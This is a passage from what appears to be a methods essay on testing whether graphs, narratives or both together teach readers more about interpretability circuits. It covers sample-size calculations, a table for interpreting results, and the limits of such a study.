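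A study that had people answer only with diagrams would report a 24-point lead for the graph, but more than half of that lead would come from the way people answered. The 10-point lead when people answer in words is much better evidence that the graph taught people more, because answering in words should, if anything, favour those who read a narrative.

Researchers should choose their main comparisons before they collect data and publish the plan, as Truss and colleagues did for their study of text beside visualisations. Three comparisons would cover the important questions: the graph against the narrative, the combined format against the graph, and the combined format against the narrative shown twice.

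### How many readers

The number of readers depends on the smallest difference worth finding and on how much individual scores vary. For a two-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

readers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If the standard deviation is 20 points and the smallest difference of interest is 10, this gives 2 × 7.85 × 4, or about 63 readers per group and 315 in all. Splitting the 5% significance level between the three main comparisons raises the number to 84 per group. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 250 per group, even without that adjustment.

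The 20 points are an assumption that a pilot study should check. If readers get around half of 24 questions right, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 10 points, and real differences between readers would add to that. With only four questions, luck alone would give a standard deviation of 25 points, which is another reason to use several circuits.

Testing the interaction takes more people than the formula gives. Each reader answers only 12 of the main questions in each mode, so chance alone gives the difference between a reader's two scores a standard deviation of about 20 points. Detecting that the graph's lead is 10 points larger on diagrams than in words would take at least 66 readers per group, and probably many more.

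The same arithmetic weakens the conclusion that format does not matter for the egg cooker. Chakraborty and colleagues planned for a small effect of *d* = 0.2 and calculated that they needed 62 people per format. By the formula above, comparing two formats at that effect size takes 393 people per format. With the 71 per format they had, they could reliably detect only differences of about *d* = 0.47 or larger, so they could easily have missed a moderate advantage for one format.

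Studying beginners and engineers separately would double the number of participants, and 315 interpretability engineers are unlikely to volunteer an hour each. A realistic compromise is to run a full study with beginners and a smaller one with engineers. With 30 engineers per group, researchers could detect a difference of about 14 points.

### Reading the results

| Result | Most likely meaning |
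|---|---|
| People with no explanation score as high as everyone else | The explanations added nothing that the questions could detect |
| Graph readers beat narrative readers in both answer modes | The graph taught them more |
| Graph readers lead only on the diagram | The answer sheet helped them |
| Combined readers beat both graph readers and those with two narratives | The formats complement each other |
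| Combined readers tie with those who read two narratives, and both beat people who read one | Saying everything twice helps, with or without a picture |
| Formats tie on new prompts but differ on interventions | One format taught more about the mechanism, and an output test would have missed it |
| A format leads only on retention | People remember more of it but can't do more with it |

The interpretation of the first result depends on the average scores. If every group averages 90%, the questions are too easy. If every group averages near 25%, either the explanations failed or the questions are too hard, and the retention scores would help to decide which. If combined readers beat those given two narratives but only match graph readers, the benefit probably comes mostly from the graph, and the prose adds little.

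If two formats tie, one may still be slightly better. With 63 people per group and a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval around a difference of zero runs from about −7 to 7 points. That would be good evidence against a 10-point advantage for either format, but a 5-point advantage would still be quite possible. To show that two formats are equally good, researchers should decide beforehand the largest difference they would ignore, then recruit enough people for the whole interval to fall within that difference in either direction.

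The results could also vary by circuit. If readers do better with the graph on five circuits but much worse on the sixth, the exception may be more interesting than the average. The sixth graph's arrows might cross, or the circuit's steps might happen in an order that is easier to tell as a story. Six circuits are too few to establish why, but they would suggest what to test next.

### What the test would leave open

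The experiment would compare particular graphs with particular narratives, and a better designer or writer could change the result. Someone skilled in each format should therefore produce it and revise it over several rounds of testing with pilot readers.

Giving each format the same content also has a drawback. A graph can print the exact weight of every arrow without much clutter, while a narrative with the same numbers would be very tedious to read. Cutting the numbers from both makes the comparison fair but removes something that graphs do well. The test can therefore show which format better conveys a given set of claims, but not which format is best when its author can choose what to include.

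The test would use small, fairly clean circuits. Anthropic's researchers present their findings as simplified diagrams, but they describe the interactive interface they use themselves as fairly complex and slow to learn. A format that works best for a circuit of seven boxes may not work best for one with hundreds of features, or for a tool that lets people click on a box to see what activates it. ELIA's students preferred interactive views, which a test on static pages can't evaluate.

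Nor would high scores show that the explanations are accurate beyond the questions asked, because researchers would have dropped the questions with unstable answers.

Finally, everyone in the experiment has to study the explanation, so it would take a practical task to show whether people use the format they understand best.
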